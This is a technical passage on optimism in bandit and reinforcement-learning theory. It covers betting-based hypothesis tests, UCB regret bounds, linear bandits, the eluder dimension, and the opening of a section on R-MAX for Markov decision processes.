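An agent can bias the average reward it records for an arm by deciding when to stop pulling based on the rewards so far. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The agent pulls it once, leaves for good if it gets 0, and pulls once more if it gets 1. The average it records is 0 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4, so the expected average is 0.375, although the arm's mean is 0.5. The expected average is too low because the agent stops after an unlucky first pull, so later rewards can't offset it.

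A bettor can test the true value 0.5 by betting on the rival value 0.4. A 0 multiplies his capital by 1.2 and a 1 multiplies it by 0.8. His expected final capital is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.96, which equals 1. The agent's leaving after a loss does not change this expectation, because each bet was fair when the bettor placed it.

The same holds for any two environments and any policy. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $\nu$ a rival, and let $\nu(o,r\mid h,a)$ be the probability under $\nu$ of observation $o$ and reward $r$ after history $h$ and action $a$. A bettor who believes $\nu$ and bets at the odds of $\mu$ has the capital

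$$Z_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\nu(o_i,r_i\mid h_{i-1},a_i)}{\mu(o_i,r_i\mid h_{i-1},a_i)}.$$

Once the agent has taken action $a_t$, the expected capital after the next outcome is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[Z_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t] = Z_{t-1}\sum_{o,r}\mu(o,r\mid h_{t-1},a_t)\,\frac{\nu(o,r\mid h_{t-1},a_t)}{\mu(o,r\mid h_{t-1},a_t)} = Z_{t-1}\sum_{o,r}\nu(o,r\mid h_{t-1},a_t) = Z_{t-1}.$$

(If $\nu$ allows outcomes that are impossible under $\mu$, the last sum runs only over outcomes possible under $\mu$, and the capital falls on average.) The calculation works for each action separately, so the agent can choose its actions in any way, including by using the whole history, tossing a coin, or even looking at the bettor's capital. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale, and one that starts at 1 and never goes below 0 is a test martingale.

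Ville proved that the probability of a test martingale ever reaching $1/z$ is at most $z$. A bettor who stops as soon as he has $1/z$ has expected capital of at most 1, the amount he started with. If he reached $1/z$ with probability greater than $z$, his expected capital would exceed 1. Sunehag and Hutter use a form of the same inequality due to the probabilist Joseph Doob.

Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) build on this in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*. They consider a drug company that wants to know whether any version of a treatment works, but sees only the outcome of the version each patient receives. Each version is an arm. They prove that if the bet on each arm is fair or worse when all versions are ineffective, the product of the bets on the chosen arms keeps its error guarantee however the company chooses. The proof is short, and they regard choosing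 the arms as the harder problem. Their rule for choosing is also optimistic, but it favours the arm that might yield the most evidence rather than the most reward. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) uses the same kind of bets to test a separate hypothesis about each of several treatments.

The bettor has to use the odds for the action actually taken, because other odds can make a correct hypothesis look false. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the agent's hypothesis has both probabilities right. The agent settles on the better arm, but somebody tests the hypothesis at the odds for a randomly chosen arm, 0.5. A bettor who knows which arm the agent is pulling multiplies his capital by 1.8 after a 1 and by 0.2 after a 0, for an expected multiplier of 1.64 per round, and soon appears to refute the hypothesis.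 Bortolato (2026) proves in *Betting against the simulator* that such false alarms become certain in the long run if the agent settles on one action in this way.

Bortolato's own test is for hypotheses that can be simulated but whose probabilities nobody can write down. After each real outcome, the tester runs the simulator $M$ times for the same action and the same current state. A scoring rule fixed beforehand gives each of the $M+1$ outcomes a positive number, and the bettor's capital is multiplied by $M+1$ times the real outcome's share of the total. If the simulator is accurate, the real outcome has the same expected share as each simulated one, $1/(M+1)$, so the bet is fair. In simulated trials of insulin-dosing strategies, the correct version of the test raised false alarms in 2 per cent of trials, while a version that ignored the participants' histories raised them in 95 per cent.

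The agent still can't test actions it doesn't take, a restriction Bortolato states explicitly. So h3, which is wrong only about arm C, survives with random rewards just as it did without them.

### Discarding hypotheses by likelihood ratio

An agent can't calculate $Z_t$, because it doesn't know which hypothesis is $\mu$. Sunehag and Hutter have it compare each hypothesis with the one that currently fits the record best. Given a threshold $z$ between 0 and 1, the surviving hypotheses are

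$$\mathcal{M}_t = \left\{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_{t-1} : \frac{\nu(h_t\mid a_{1:t})}{\max_{\tilde\nu\in\mathcal{M}}\tilde\nu(h_t\mid a_{1:t})} > z\right\},$$

where $\nu(h_t\mid a_{1:t})$ is the probability under $\nu$ of everything the agent has received, given its actions. With $z = 0.01$, a hypothesis goes when some other one makes the record at least a hundred times more probable. In betting terms, each hypothesis faces a bettor for every rival and goes when any of them reaches 100. The agent then acts optimistically on the survivors, comparing their promises afresh at every step.

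The rule discards the true hypothesis only if a bettor against it reaches $1/z$. Each rival's bettor does so with probability at most $z$, so the chance that any of them ever does is at most $z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, which is 4 per cent for five hypotheses and $z = 0.01$. For example, if A pays 1 on each of its first five pulls, which happens about once in 400 runs, the record is 243 times more probable under h1 than under the truth. The rule then discards the truth, along with h2, h3 and h4, which agree with it about A.

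Unless such an accident happens, the agent behaves much as it did without noise. It pulls A until it refutes h1, which takes about five pulls instead of one and loses about 1.5 units of reward instead of 0.3. It then moves to B because of h2. Refuting h2 takes far longer, but the agent loses no reward on these pulls because B is the best arm.

Longer lists of hypotheses need a stricter threshold. To keep the risk below 1 per cent with a million hypotheses, $z$ must be about $10^{-8}$. The bettor's capital then has to reach a hundred million instead of a hundred, but because it grows exponentially, refuting h1 takes fewer than twenty pulls instead of five.

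Theorem 37 of Sunehag and Hutter's paper is the noisy counterpart of their result for deterministic environments. If the true environment is in the finite class $\mathcal{M}$, then with probability at least $1 - z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which the agent's expected discounted reward stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable from its current situation.

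A random hypothesis can survive forever and still be slightly wrong, so the proof can't rely on the fact that a deterministic hypothesis predicts everything correctly if it is never contradicted. Suppose that under some hypothesis B pays with probability $0.6 + 0.2/t$ in round $t$, when the true probability is always 0.6. The errors shrink so fast that the observations never provide much evidence against the hypothesis, but the errors also soon become too small to matter. Sunehag and Hutter show that, with probability 1, either a hypothesis's likelihood ratio to the truth goes to 0 and the agent discards it, or its predictions under the agent's policy merge with the true ones. In the second case, the reward it predicts for that policy converges to the reward the policy actually earns. The promise need not be exactly right at any finite time, which is why the theorem has an $\varepsilon$.

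The merging result derives from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Vovk (2023) proved a betting version in *Convergence of opinions*. If two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the whole future, either at least one of them is discredited or their forecasts converge.

Theorem 37 gives no rate, and its threshold is fixed. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of rejecting the true hypothesis and settling permanently on a worse arm, its expected regret still grows in proportion to the horizon. To avoid this, the designer must make false refutations less likely as the horizon grows.

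### One interval per arm

In an ordinary bandit, an arm's mean could be any number in a range, so there are infinitely many hypotheses, but the agent can in principle still test each one. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) describes how to do this by running a separate series of bets against every candidate mean and keeping the values against which the capital has stayed below $1/\alpha$. The values kept are the surviving hypotheses about that arm. They form a set at each time, and the series of these sets is a confidence sequence, which means that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every set contains the true mean.

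The best-known optimistic algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), follows from a particular choice of bets. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the horizon is $N$ rounds. To test whether an arm's mean is $m$, let the bettor's capital change by a factor of $e^{\lambda(m-r)-\lambda^2/2}$ after each reward $r$, for a fixed $\lambda > 0$. He gains when rewards fall short of $m$. A standard lemma of Wassily Hoeffding's guarantees that the expected factor is at most 1 if the mean really is $m$, whatever the distribution of the rewards. After $t$ pulls with average reward $\bar r$, his capital is

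$$\exp\left(t\lambda(m-\bar r) - \tfrac{1}{2}t\lambda^2\right).$$

If he chose $\lambda = 2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$, his capital is at least $N^2$ exactly when $m$ exceeds $\bar r$ by $2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ or more. The agent therefore treats all values from there up as refuted, and the upper limit for the arm's mean is

$$\bar r + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{t}}.$$

The added term is the exploration bonus. For $N = 10{,}000$, it is 6.1 after one pull, 0.61 after 100 and 0.2 after about 920. The best $\lambda$ depends on $t$, which the agent decides as it goes, so the proof uses a separate bettor for each number of pulls from 1 to $N$. Each bettor reaches $N^2$ against the true mean with probability at most $1/N^2$. The chance that the upper limit for a given arm is ever too low is therefore at most $N \times 1/N^2 = 1/N$.

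A hypothesis about the whole bandit assigns each arm one of its surviving values. The arm with the highest upper limit has the highest promised reward, so an optimist pulls it. As Kosoy states it, UCB pulls every arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest average plus bonus, so the agent never has to list any hypotheses.

The either-or argument now takes a quantitative form. Say the best arm has mean $\mu^*$ and the agent pulls arm $i$, with mean $\mu_i$, after $t$ earlier pulls of it. If no true mean lies outside its limits, then

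$$\mu^* \;\le\; \text{upper limit of the best arm} \;\le\; \text{upper limit of arm } i \;\le\; \mu_i + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{t}}.$$

The middle step is the optimistic choice. The last holds because the average exceeds the mean by at most one bonus and the limit adds another. So the gap $\Delta = \mu^* - \mu_i$, which is what the pull costs, is at most $4\sqrt{\ln N/t}$. Either the arm is nearly as good as promised, or the agent has pulled it only a few times and this pull will narrow its interval. Rearranged, the inequality reads

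$$t \le \frac{16\ln N}{\Delta^2},$$

and after that many pulls the agent leaves the arm alone.

Take two arms with means 0.5 and 0.3 and a horizon of 10,000 rounds. Then $\ln N = 9.21$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.04$, so the limit on pulls of the worse arm is 16 × 9.21 / 0.04, or 3,684. If a bound fails, the agent might pull the worse arm in all 10,000 rounds, but the chance of a relevant failure is about 1 in 10,000, so this adds about one expected pull. The expected number of pulls of the worse arm is therefore at most about 3,700, which gives an expected regret of at most about 740. An agent that chose at random would have an expected regret of 1,000.

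This guarantee is weak because the horizon is short for such a small gap. Over a million rounds, the bound rises only to about 5,500 pulls of the worse arm, or half a per cent of the total. The bound also assumes bad luck throughout. If both arms' averages equal their true means, the two upper limits are equal after about 535 pulls of the worse arm, which gives a regret of about 107.

### What noise costs at best

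Adding up the gap times the number of pulls for each worse arm gives a bound that is logarithmic in the horizon. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ arms and $g$ for the gap between the best mean and the next best, Kosoy gives it as

$$\text{Regret}(N) \le \frac{16\,|\mathcal{A}|\ln N}{g} + 3|\mathcal{A}|.$$

This is useless if the gap is tiny. With two arms 0.01 apart, it allows a regret of about 29,500 over 10,000 rounds, when an agent that always pulled the worse arm would lose 100. A second bound avoids the gap altogether. A pull that follows $t$ earlier pulls of the same arm costs at most $4\sqrt{\ln N/t}$, so $T$ pulls of one arm cost at most about $8\sqrt{T\ln N}$. The total is largest when the agent spreads its pulls evenly over the arms, which leads to

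$$\text{Regret}(N) \le 8\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|N\ln N} + 3|\mathcal{A}|.$$

For two arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 3,440. It is larger than the 740 above because it has to hold for every possible pair of arms. But it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round goes to 0 whatever the arms are.

No policy can do much better in the worst case. For any policy and horizon there is a bandit with rewards of −1 and 1 on which the regret is at least $\tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|N}$, and a refinement of UCB matches this growth rate by removing the logarithm. Betting explains the square root. If two arms have means near 0 that differ by 0.01, a bettor who knows the difference gains only about 0.00005 per pull in the logarithm of his capital. After 10,000 pulls he has typically multiplied his capital by about 1.6, which is too little to refute a hypothesis. The agent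 is therefore still more or less guessing, and each wrong guess loses 0.01 on average, so the total loss is of the order of $\sqrt{N}$.

Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that the logarithm is unavoidable when the gap is fixed. To stop pulling the worse arm, an agent must refute the hypothesis that this arm is slightly better than the other one. To be wrong at most about once in $N$ runs, it needs a bettor to multiply his capital by about $N$. Suppose the arms with means 0.5 and 0.3 pay only −1 or 1. Each pull of the worse arm then adds 0.0247 on average to the logarithm of the bettor's capital, so he needs 9.21 / 0.0247, or about 370 pulls. The result holds in the limit of long horizons, so this number is only a guide at 10,000 rounds. Still, it is not far below the 535 pulls that UCB makes with average luck, which suggests that most of the difference between 535 and 3,700 comes from loose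 estimates in the proof rather than unnecessary pulls by the algorithm. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) finds that the Lai–Robbins formula accurately describes the regret of a standard version of UCB when the gap, measured in standard deviations of the reward, is much larger than $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|\ln N/N}$. Here that threshold is about 0.04 and the gap is a little over 0.2. For gaps near or below the threshold, the formula can be far from the actual regret. For two arms with means near 0 that differ by 0.01, it gives a regret of about 1,800 over 10,000 rounds, although the regret cannot exceed 100.

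These guarantees assume that each arm's mean stays constant. If a mean drifts, an old refutation may no longer hold. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) handles this by dividing time into blocks, starting new bets on the means in each block, and widening the intervals by the most that a mean could have moved since the block began. One version also reserves a fixed number of pulls for every arm in each block, because the agent can't learn that an abandoned arm has improved without pulling it.

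They also assume that the agent can collect more rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) introduces learning by interaction with UCB, but uses the lower limits of the confidence intervals for learning from a fixed set of old data. Without further pulls, the agent cannot refute an inflated promise, and it earns less reward by acting on it.

Both upper bounds grow with the number of arms, because UCB estimates each arm's expected reward only from pulls of that arm. With a million arms and 10,000 rounds, the agent could not pull every arm even once. It can do better only if its hypotheses relate the arms' expected rewards to one another. In linear bandits, for example, the expected reward is a linear function of an arm's known features, so every pull provides evidence about many arms.

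## How many times optimism can be wrong

Refuting one hypothesis helps an optimistic agent little if a million others can turn out to be wrong in the same way. With many arms, the number of times optimism can be wrong depends on how much a worse-than-expected result from one arm reveals about the others.

### One hypothesis at a time

Suppose one of $n$ arms always gives a reward of 1, the rest always give 0, and the agent doesn't know which arm gives 1. It has $n$ hypotheses, each predicting a reward of 1 from a different arm. When it pulls an arm and gets 0, it refutes exactly one hypothesis, and the others still predict a reward of 1. In the worst case, it gets $n-1$ zeros before it reaches the rewarding arm. If every arm is equally likely to be the rewarding one, it expects $(n-1)/2$ zeros, or about 500,000 with a million arms.

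Any policy, optimistic or not, has this problem, because each pull tests only one candidate. Sunehag and Hutter accept that a bound for arbitrary finite classes has to grow in proportion to the number of environments. In a worse case, from Russo and Van Roy's *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), the arms are all the numbers between 0 and 1, and the one that gives a reward is drawn uniformly at random. Any algorithm then has an expected regret of 1 in every round.

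Prediction is easy in the same problem. A forecaster who always predicts a reward of 0 for a randomly chosen arm is wrong on average once in $n$ rounds. The agent, however, has to find the one arm for which that prediction is wrong.

### Laws that many environments share

Most problems have more structure. Sunehag and Hutter describe an observation as a list of features, one of which is the reward. A law is a function that takes a history and an action and predicts some of the features. A set of laws is complete if, after every history and action, at least one law predicts each feature. It is coherent if its laws never contradict each other. A complete and coherent set defines exactly one environment.

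With 20 lamps, each always on or always off, there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible environments, but 40 laws generate them all: "lamp 1 is on", "lamp 1 is off", and so on. If the agent sees that lamp 7 is off, it can discard the law "lamp 7 is on" and the 524,288 environments that contain it. Coherence makes this safe. If laws could disagree, an environment might sometimes follow a law and sometimes override it, so a failure of the law would not refute every environment that used it.

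Whatever contradicts an environment contradicts at least one of its laws. Suppose the true environment is one that the set of laws $\mathcal{T}$ generates, and every environment needs at least $l$ laws. The true environment's laws never fail, so at most $|\mathcal{T}|-l$ laws can. Theorem 36 therefore replaces $K$, the number of contradictions, with $|\mathcal{T}|-l$ in the earlier bound on bad steps. For the lamps, $|\mathcal{T}|-l$ is 40 − 20 = 20. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, as before, the bound is about 920 steps, whereas counting environments would give about 48 million.

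Even 20 is too many here, since the agent sees all the lamps at once and its first observation refutes every false law. The count is more realistic for 20 arms that each always pay 0 or always pay 1. A law such as "arm 7 pays 1" implies nothing about the other arms, so if only one arm pays, an optimist can get 19 zeros before finding it.

Laws of this kind don't help an agent search a million arms for the one that gives a reward, because the number of laws grows with the number of arms. Any class of environments has a trivial set of laws, one for each complete environment, and some classes have no better set.

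### Linear rewards and a shrinking ellipsoid

In a stochastic linear bandit, each arm is a vector $x$ of $D$ known features. Its expected reward is $x^{\top}\theta^*$, the sum of these features weighted by an unknown vector $\theta^*$. There may be infinitely many arms, and there are infinitely many candidates for $\theta^*$.

When rewards are linear in an arm's features and there is no noise, the possible disappointments are still easy to count. If the arm (1, 0) gives a reward of 0.5 and the arm (0, 1) gives 0.2, then the arm (0.6, 0.8) must give 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.46. In general, if an arm's features are a weighted sum of those of arms already pulled, all surviving hypotheses predict the same, correct reward for it, so it can't disappoint. Only an arm whose features are linearly independent of the earlier ones can, and with $D$ features the learner can pull at most $D$ such arms.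 With ten features, an optimistic learner can therefore be disappointed at most ten times, even if it has a million arms.

With noise, each pull narrows down $\theta^*$ but does not determine it exactly. The surviving hypotheses form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in $D$ dimensions that is thin in the directions the agent has explored and long in the others. Dani, Hayes and Kakade used this idea in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback* to build an optimistic algorithm called Confidence Ball. Kosoy's version starts by picking the $D$ arms whose feature vectors, as the columns of a matrix $B$, maximize $|\det B|$. It sets $X = BB^{\top}$ and $\eta = 0$. On each round $n$, up to the horizon $N$, it does the following.

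1. It sets $\beta = \max\left(128D\ln n\,\ln(Nn^2),\ \left(\tfrac{8}{3}\ln(Nn^2)\right)^2\right)$.
2. It computes the estimate $\hat\theta = X^{-1}\eta$, which is essentially the least-squares fit to the rewards so far, and keeps every $\theta$ with $(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}X(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\beta$.
3. It pulls the arm $x$ for which some surviving $\theta$ gives the highest value of $x^{\top}\theta$.
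4. It receives a reward $r$, adds $xx^{\top}$ to $X$ and adds $rx$ to $\eta$.

The highest value that any surviving $\theta$ gives to an arm is

$$x^{\top}\hat\theta + \sqrt{\beta}\,w, \qquad w = \sqrt{x^{\top}X^{-1}x}.$$

This is again an estimate plus an exploration bonus. If the arms are the $D$ unit vectors, so no two arms share a feature, $w$ is $1/\sqrt{1+t}$ after $t$ pulls of the arm, and the bonus shrinks as UCB's does.

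The determinant of $X$ measures how much the agent has learned, since the volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to $\beta^{D/2}/\sqrt{\det X}$. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári) gives a clean form of the argument that uses this determinant to limit mistakes. To keep the formulas short, let $X$ start as the identity matrix and let every feature vector have length at most 1.

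As with UCB, a pull can cost at most twice the bonus, here $2\sqrt{\beta}\,w$, so an expensive mistake requires a large $w$. But a pull with a large $w$ also makes the determinant jump, because

$$\det(X + xx^{\top}) = (1+w^2)\det X.$$

The determinant can't jump often. The sum of the diagonal entries of $X$ starts at $D$ and grows by at most 1 per pull, and for a given sum the determinant is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. After $N$ pulls,

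$$\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1+w_t^2) = \det X_N \le \left(1+\frac{N}{D}\right)^{D}.$$

For ten features and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is about $10^{30}$. Each pull with $w$ of at least 1/2 multiplies the determinant by at least 1.25, and $1.25^{310}$ exceeds that limit. So there are at most 309 such pulls, however many arms there are.

To get from here to regret, note that $w^2 \le 2\ln(1+w^2)$ when $w$ is at most 1. The squares $w_t^2$ therefore add up to at most $2D\ln(1+N/D)$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

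$$\text{Regret} \le 2\sqrt{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t \le 2\sqrt{\beta}\sqrt{2ND\ln(1+N/D)}$$

as long as $\theta^*$ stays in the ellipsoid. One factor of $\sqrt{D}$ comes from the number of directions in which the agent can still be surprised. The other comes from $\beta$, which itself grows in proportion to $D$ because the ellipsoid has to allow for errors in all directions at once. Together they give a regret of order $D\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithms.

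The exact guarantee that Kosoy quotes for Confidence Ball is

$$\text{Regret}(N) \le D\sqrt{3072\,N(\ln N)^3} + 2.$$

Dani and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order $D\sqrt{N}$, so the guarantee's growth rate can be improved only in its logarithmic factors. But its constant is large. With rewards between −1 and 1, no agent can lose more than $2N$, and for ten features the guarantee drops below that trivial limit only after about 640 million rounds.

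Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues shrank the ellipsoid. In the betting terms used above, their bettor spreads his capital over bets in every direction at once. They report that several earlier papers made errors because they overlooked that the agent's choices depend on past rewards. The smaller ellipsoid improves the bound by a factor of only about $\sqrt{\ln N}$, but in their experiments the regret fell by an order of magnitude. They also used the determinant to save computation: the agent looks for a new optimistic hypothesis only when the determinant has grown by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2, then for ten features and 10,000 rounds the agent searches only about a hundred times. In their experiment, one such version needed about 350 times less computation, with similar regret.

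The determinant argument has been traced back at least to work by Lai and colleagues in 1979, and it is still the standard tool. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) extends it to a starting matrix close to zero, where the agent begins with almost no information. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) constructs a sequence of pulls, with a single feature, on which the argument cannot be improved, so analyses of this type can't remove every logarithm.

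### The eluder dimension

Rewards need not be linear for one arm to carry information about another. Russo and Van Roy wanted a count of possible surprises for any class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions from arms to expected rewards. An arm $a$ is $\varepsilon$-dependent on the arms $a_1,\dots,a_k$ if every pair of functions $f,\tilde f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f(a_i)-\tilde f(a_i)\right)^2}\le\varepsilon$$

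also satisfies $f(a)-\tilde f(a)\le\varepsilon$. Otherwise it is $\varepsilon$-independent of them, which means that two hypotheses can nearly agree about all the earlier arms and still differ noticeably about this one. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence of arms in which, for some $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$, every arm is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it.

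The eluder dimension is named after an imaginary opponent, the eluder, who tries to keep picking arms whose rewards the agent can't yet predict. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of such arms. When exactly one of $n$ arms pays, it is $n-1$. (Russo and Van Roy give $n$, but the last arm's reward follows from the others.) The VC dimension, the usual measure of how many examples a supervised learner needs, is only 1 for this class. It is low because one arm's reward can reveal all the others, but this happens only if the agent pulls the paying arm. The eluder dimension treats a pull as informative only if every possible result would be informative.

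With noise, a single pull doesn't settle an arm's value, so the agent can be surprised in the same way more than once. Suppose the surviving hypotheses are those whose predictions for the arms pulled so far lie within $\sqrt{\beta}$ of the least-squares fit, measured by the same root of summed squares. Call an arm wide if two surviving hypotheses differ about it by more than $\varepsilon$. Russo and Van Roy prove that the agent pulls a wide arm at most

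$$\left(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\right)\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon)$$

times. Two hypotheses that each lie within $\sqrt{\beta}$ of the fit lie within $2\sqrt{\beta}$ of each other, so their squared differences over all past pulls add up to at most $4\beta$. If they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ about the current arm, then every separate group of past pulls on which this arm depends must contribute more than $\varepsilon^2$ to that sum. There can be fewer than $4\beta/\varepsilon^2$ such groups.

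We sort the wide pulls into groups one at a time, putting each pull into a group where it is independent of the pulls already in it. No group can hold more than $\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon)$ pulls. If there were more wide pulls than the bound allows, some pull would depend on too many groups.

An optimist's regret on a round is at most the width of the arm it pulls, as long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out. For expected rewards between 0 and 1, summing the widths bounds the total regret by $1+d+4\sqrt{d\beta N}$, where $d$ is the eluder dimension at scale $1/N$. For a finite class, $\beta$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Russo and Van Roy derived the bound mainly for posterior sampling, where the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it. But the limit on the number of wide pulls holds however the agent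 chooses arms.

For linear rewards the eluder dimension is of order $D\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which recovers the $D\sqrt{N}$ rate. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, asked whether it is ever small for classes that aren't linear in disguise. One of their examples has $2^{20}$ hypotheses if we use strings of 20 signs. Each arm is a string of pluses and minuses, each hypothesis picks out some of the 20 positions, and the reward is the product of the signs in those positions. (The string of 20 pluses pays 1 under every hypothesis, so suppose it isn't on offer.)

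If one arm has a minus only in position 1 and another only in position 2, the reward of the arm with minuses in both positions is the product of their rewards. The argument for noise-free linear rewards also works here, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, and it shows that there can be at most 20 surprises. But writing these rewards as an increasing function of a weighted sum of features requires at least 1,023 features.

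A small change to a linear class can make its eluder dimension grow exponentially with the number of features, $D$. Let the reward be $x^{\top}\theta+b$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, an operation called ReLU that is common in neural networks. Li and colleagues prove that if the combined vector $(\theta, b)$ can have length up to $R$, the eluder dimension is at least $(R/4\varepsilon)^{D/2}$. With 40 features, $R=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, this lower bound is $2^{20}$, or more than a million.

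A hypothesis can set $b$ so low that only arms pointing almost exactly in one direction give any reward. A 40-dimensional space has room for over a million directions far enough apart that an arm that gives a reward under one such hypothesis gives none under the others. The agent again has to search for one rewarding arm, even though only 41 numbers describe the whole environment.

### When a large dimension is harmless

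A small eluder dimension is sufficient for low regret, but not always necessary. Li and colleagues show this with a class of thresholds. The arms are numbered from 1 to $n$. Every arm from some unknown threshold upwards gives a reward of 1, and every arm below it gives 0. The eluder dimension is $n-1$ because it allows for the worst sequence of arms, which a sensible agent may never follow. An optimist that breaks ties in favour of the lowest arm can be disappointed that many times, pulling arm 1, then arm 2, and so on. But arm $n$ gives a reward of 1 under every hypothesis, so an agent that breaks ties in its favour has no regret.

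For classes with only two possible rewards, Li and colleagues show that the eluder dimension is finite exactly when the class's threshold patterns and single-paying-arm patterns are both limited in length. If the longest pattern of either kind has length $k$, the dimension lies between $k$ and $4^k$, and they prove that it can be exponentially larger than $k$. They also report one setting where a small dimension is needed. In contextual bandits, where the agent sees some information before each choice, Dylan Foster and colleagues proved lower bounds in terms of the eluder dimension for regret guarantees that adapt to easy problems.

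*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a variant of the measure that compares each hypothesis with only one reference function, usually the truth, instead of comparing all pairs. The variant is never larger than the original and suffices for all the applications in the literature.

Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, found a more serious problem in logistic models, where an S-shaped curve turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Suppose each pull gives a loss of 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. If the best arm almost never gives a loss, its outcomes have little noise, and regret should be much lower than usual. With weighted sums between $-S$ and $S$, the best arm's expected loss can be as low as about $e^{-S}$. But the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with $S$, which cancels the gain in a regret bound that multiplies the expected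 loss by the eluder dimension.

Bakhtiari and colleagues remove the problem by restricting the dimension to a small neighbourhood of the true hypothesis, where it is at most proportional to the number of features, up to logarithmic factors. Hypotheses further away can still cause a loss exponential in $S$, but this loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so it matters less over time. Their algorithm is an ordinary optimistic one, with a confidence set based on a loss function suited to probabilities. The exponential factor in the leading term of the older bounds therefore came from how the analysis counted surprises.

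*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) makes a similar separation for agents that choose two arms at a time and learn only which one won. The term that grows with the square root of the number of rounds contains a localised dimension, and the dimension for larger errors appears in a separate term that doesn't grow at that rate.

One can also try to bound regret without the eluder dimension. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) studies this for agents that must satisfy a cost constraint at every stage. It shows that covering entropy, roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable hypotheses, cannot guarantee low regret by itself but can when combined with convexity. The title slightly overstates the result, because the paper's condition on the entropy of the cost functions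 also keeps their eluder dimension small, so the paper does not give an example of successful learning where that dimension is large.

The eluder dimension depends only on the class of hypotheses, so it is the same whether or not an agent has an easy way to find out which one is true. Foster and colleagues' decision-estimation coefficient also depends on the available actions. Li and colleagues describe it as necessary and sufficient for efficient interactive learning.

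## Optimism about a whole model of the world

In a bandit, a bad pull wastes only one round. When actions also change the agent's situation, a bad action can put the agent somewhere that takes a long time to leave, and a good one may produce no reward until many steps later. An optimistic agent then has to choose among whole plans, judging each by the total reward it optimistically expects from it.

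### States, transitions and plans

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has $S$ states, with $A$ actions available in each. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward with mean $r(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. The mean reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can test the same predictions whenever it returns to a state.

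Suppose a world has two states, Low and High. In Low, the agent can stay, which gives a reward of 0.6 and leaves it in Low, or climb, which gives no reward and takes it to High with probability $p$. High has a single action, which gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to Low with probability 0.1. An agent that always climbs when in Low spends a fraction $p/(p+0.1)$ of its time in High, which is also its long-run average reward. The true $p$ is 0.1, so climbing earns 0.5 per step and staying is better. But an optimistic agent that thinks $p$ could be as high as 0.4 will climb, because climbing earns 0.8 per step under its most favourable model.

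No single reward can refute this prediction. If the average reward after a thousand steps is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the agent can conclude that its model is wrong, but not which part is wrong. An average of 0.5 fits a 0.1 chance of climbing and a 0.1 chance of falling as well as it fits 0.4 and 0.4. The agent can find the error because it also sees every transition. It sees that only one climb in ten succeeds and that falls are as rare as it expected.

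The hypotheses therefore consist of separate claims about state-action pairs, much like Sunehag and Hutter's laws. With 20 states and four actions, there are about a trillion ways to assign an action to each state, but only 80 pairs to learn about.

### R-MAX

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) set out to give optimism the formal justification it had lacked. Their algorithm, *R-max*, treats each state-action pair as either known or unknown. In the agent's model, an unknown pair gives the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ and leads to an imaginary state where the agent receives $R_{\max}$ at every step forever. The agent finds the best $T$-step plan in this model and follows it until the plan ends or another pair becomes known. A pair becomes known after a fixed number of visits, $K_1$, and the agent then replaces the imaginary outcome with the reward and transition frequencies it has observed.

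Suppose for the moment that the model is exactly right about known pairs. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average reward that the agent's plan $\pi$ really earns over $T$ steps, $\tilde U(\pi)$ the average it earns in the model, and $U^*$ the best average possible in reality. Then

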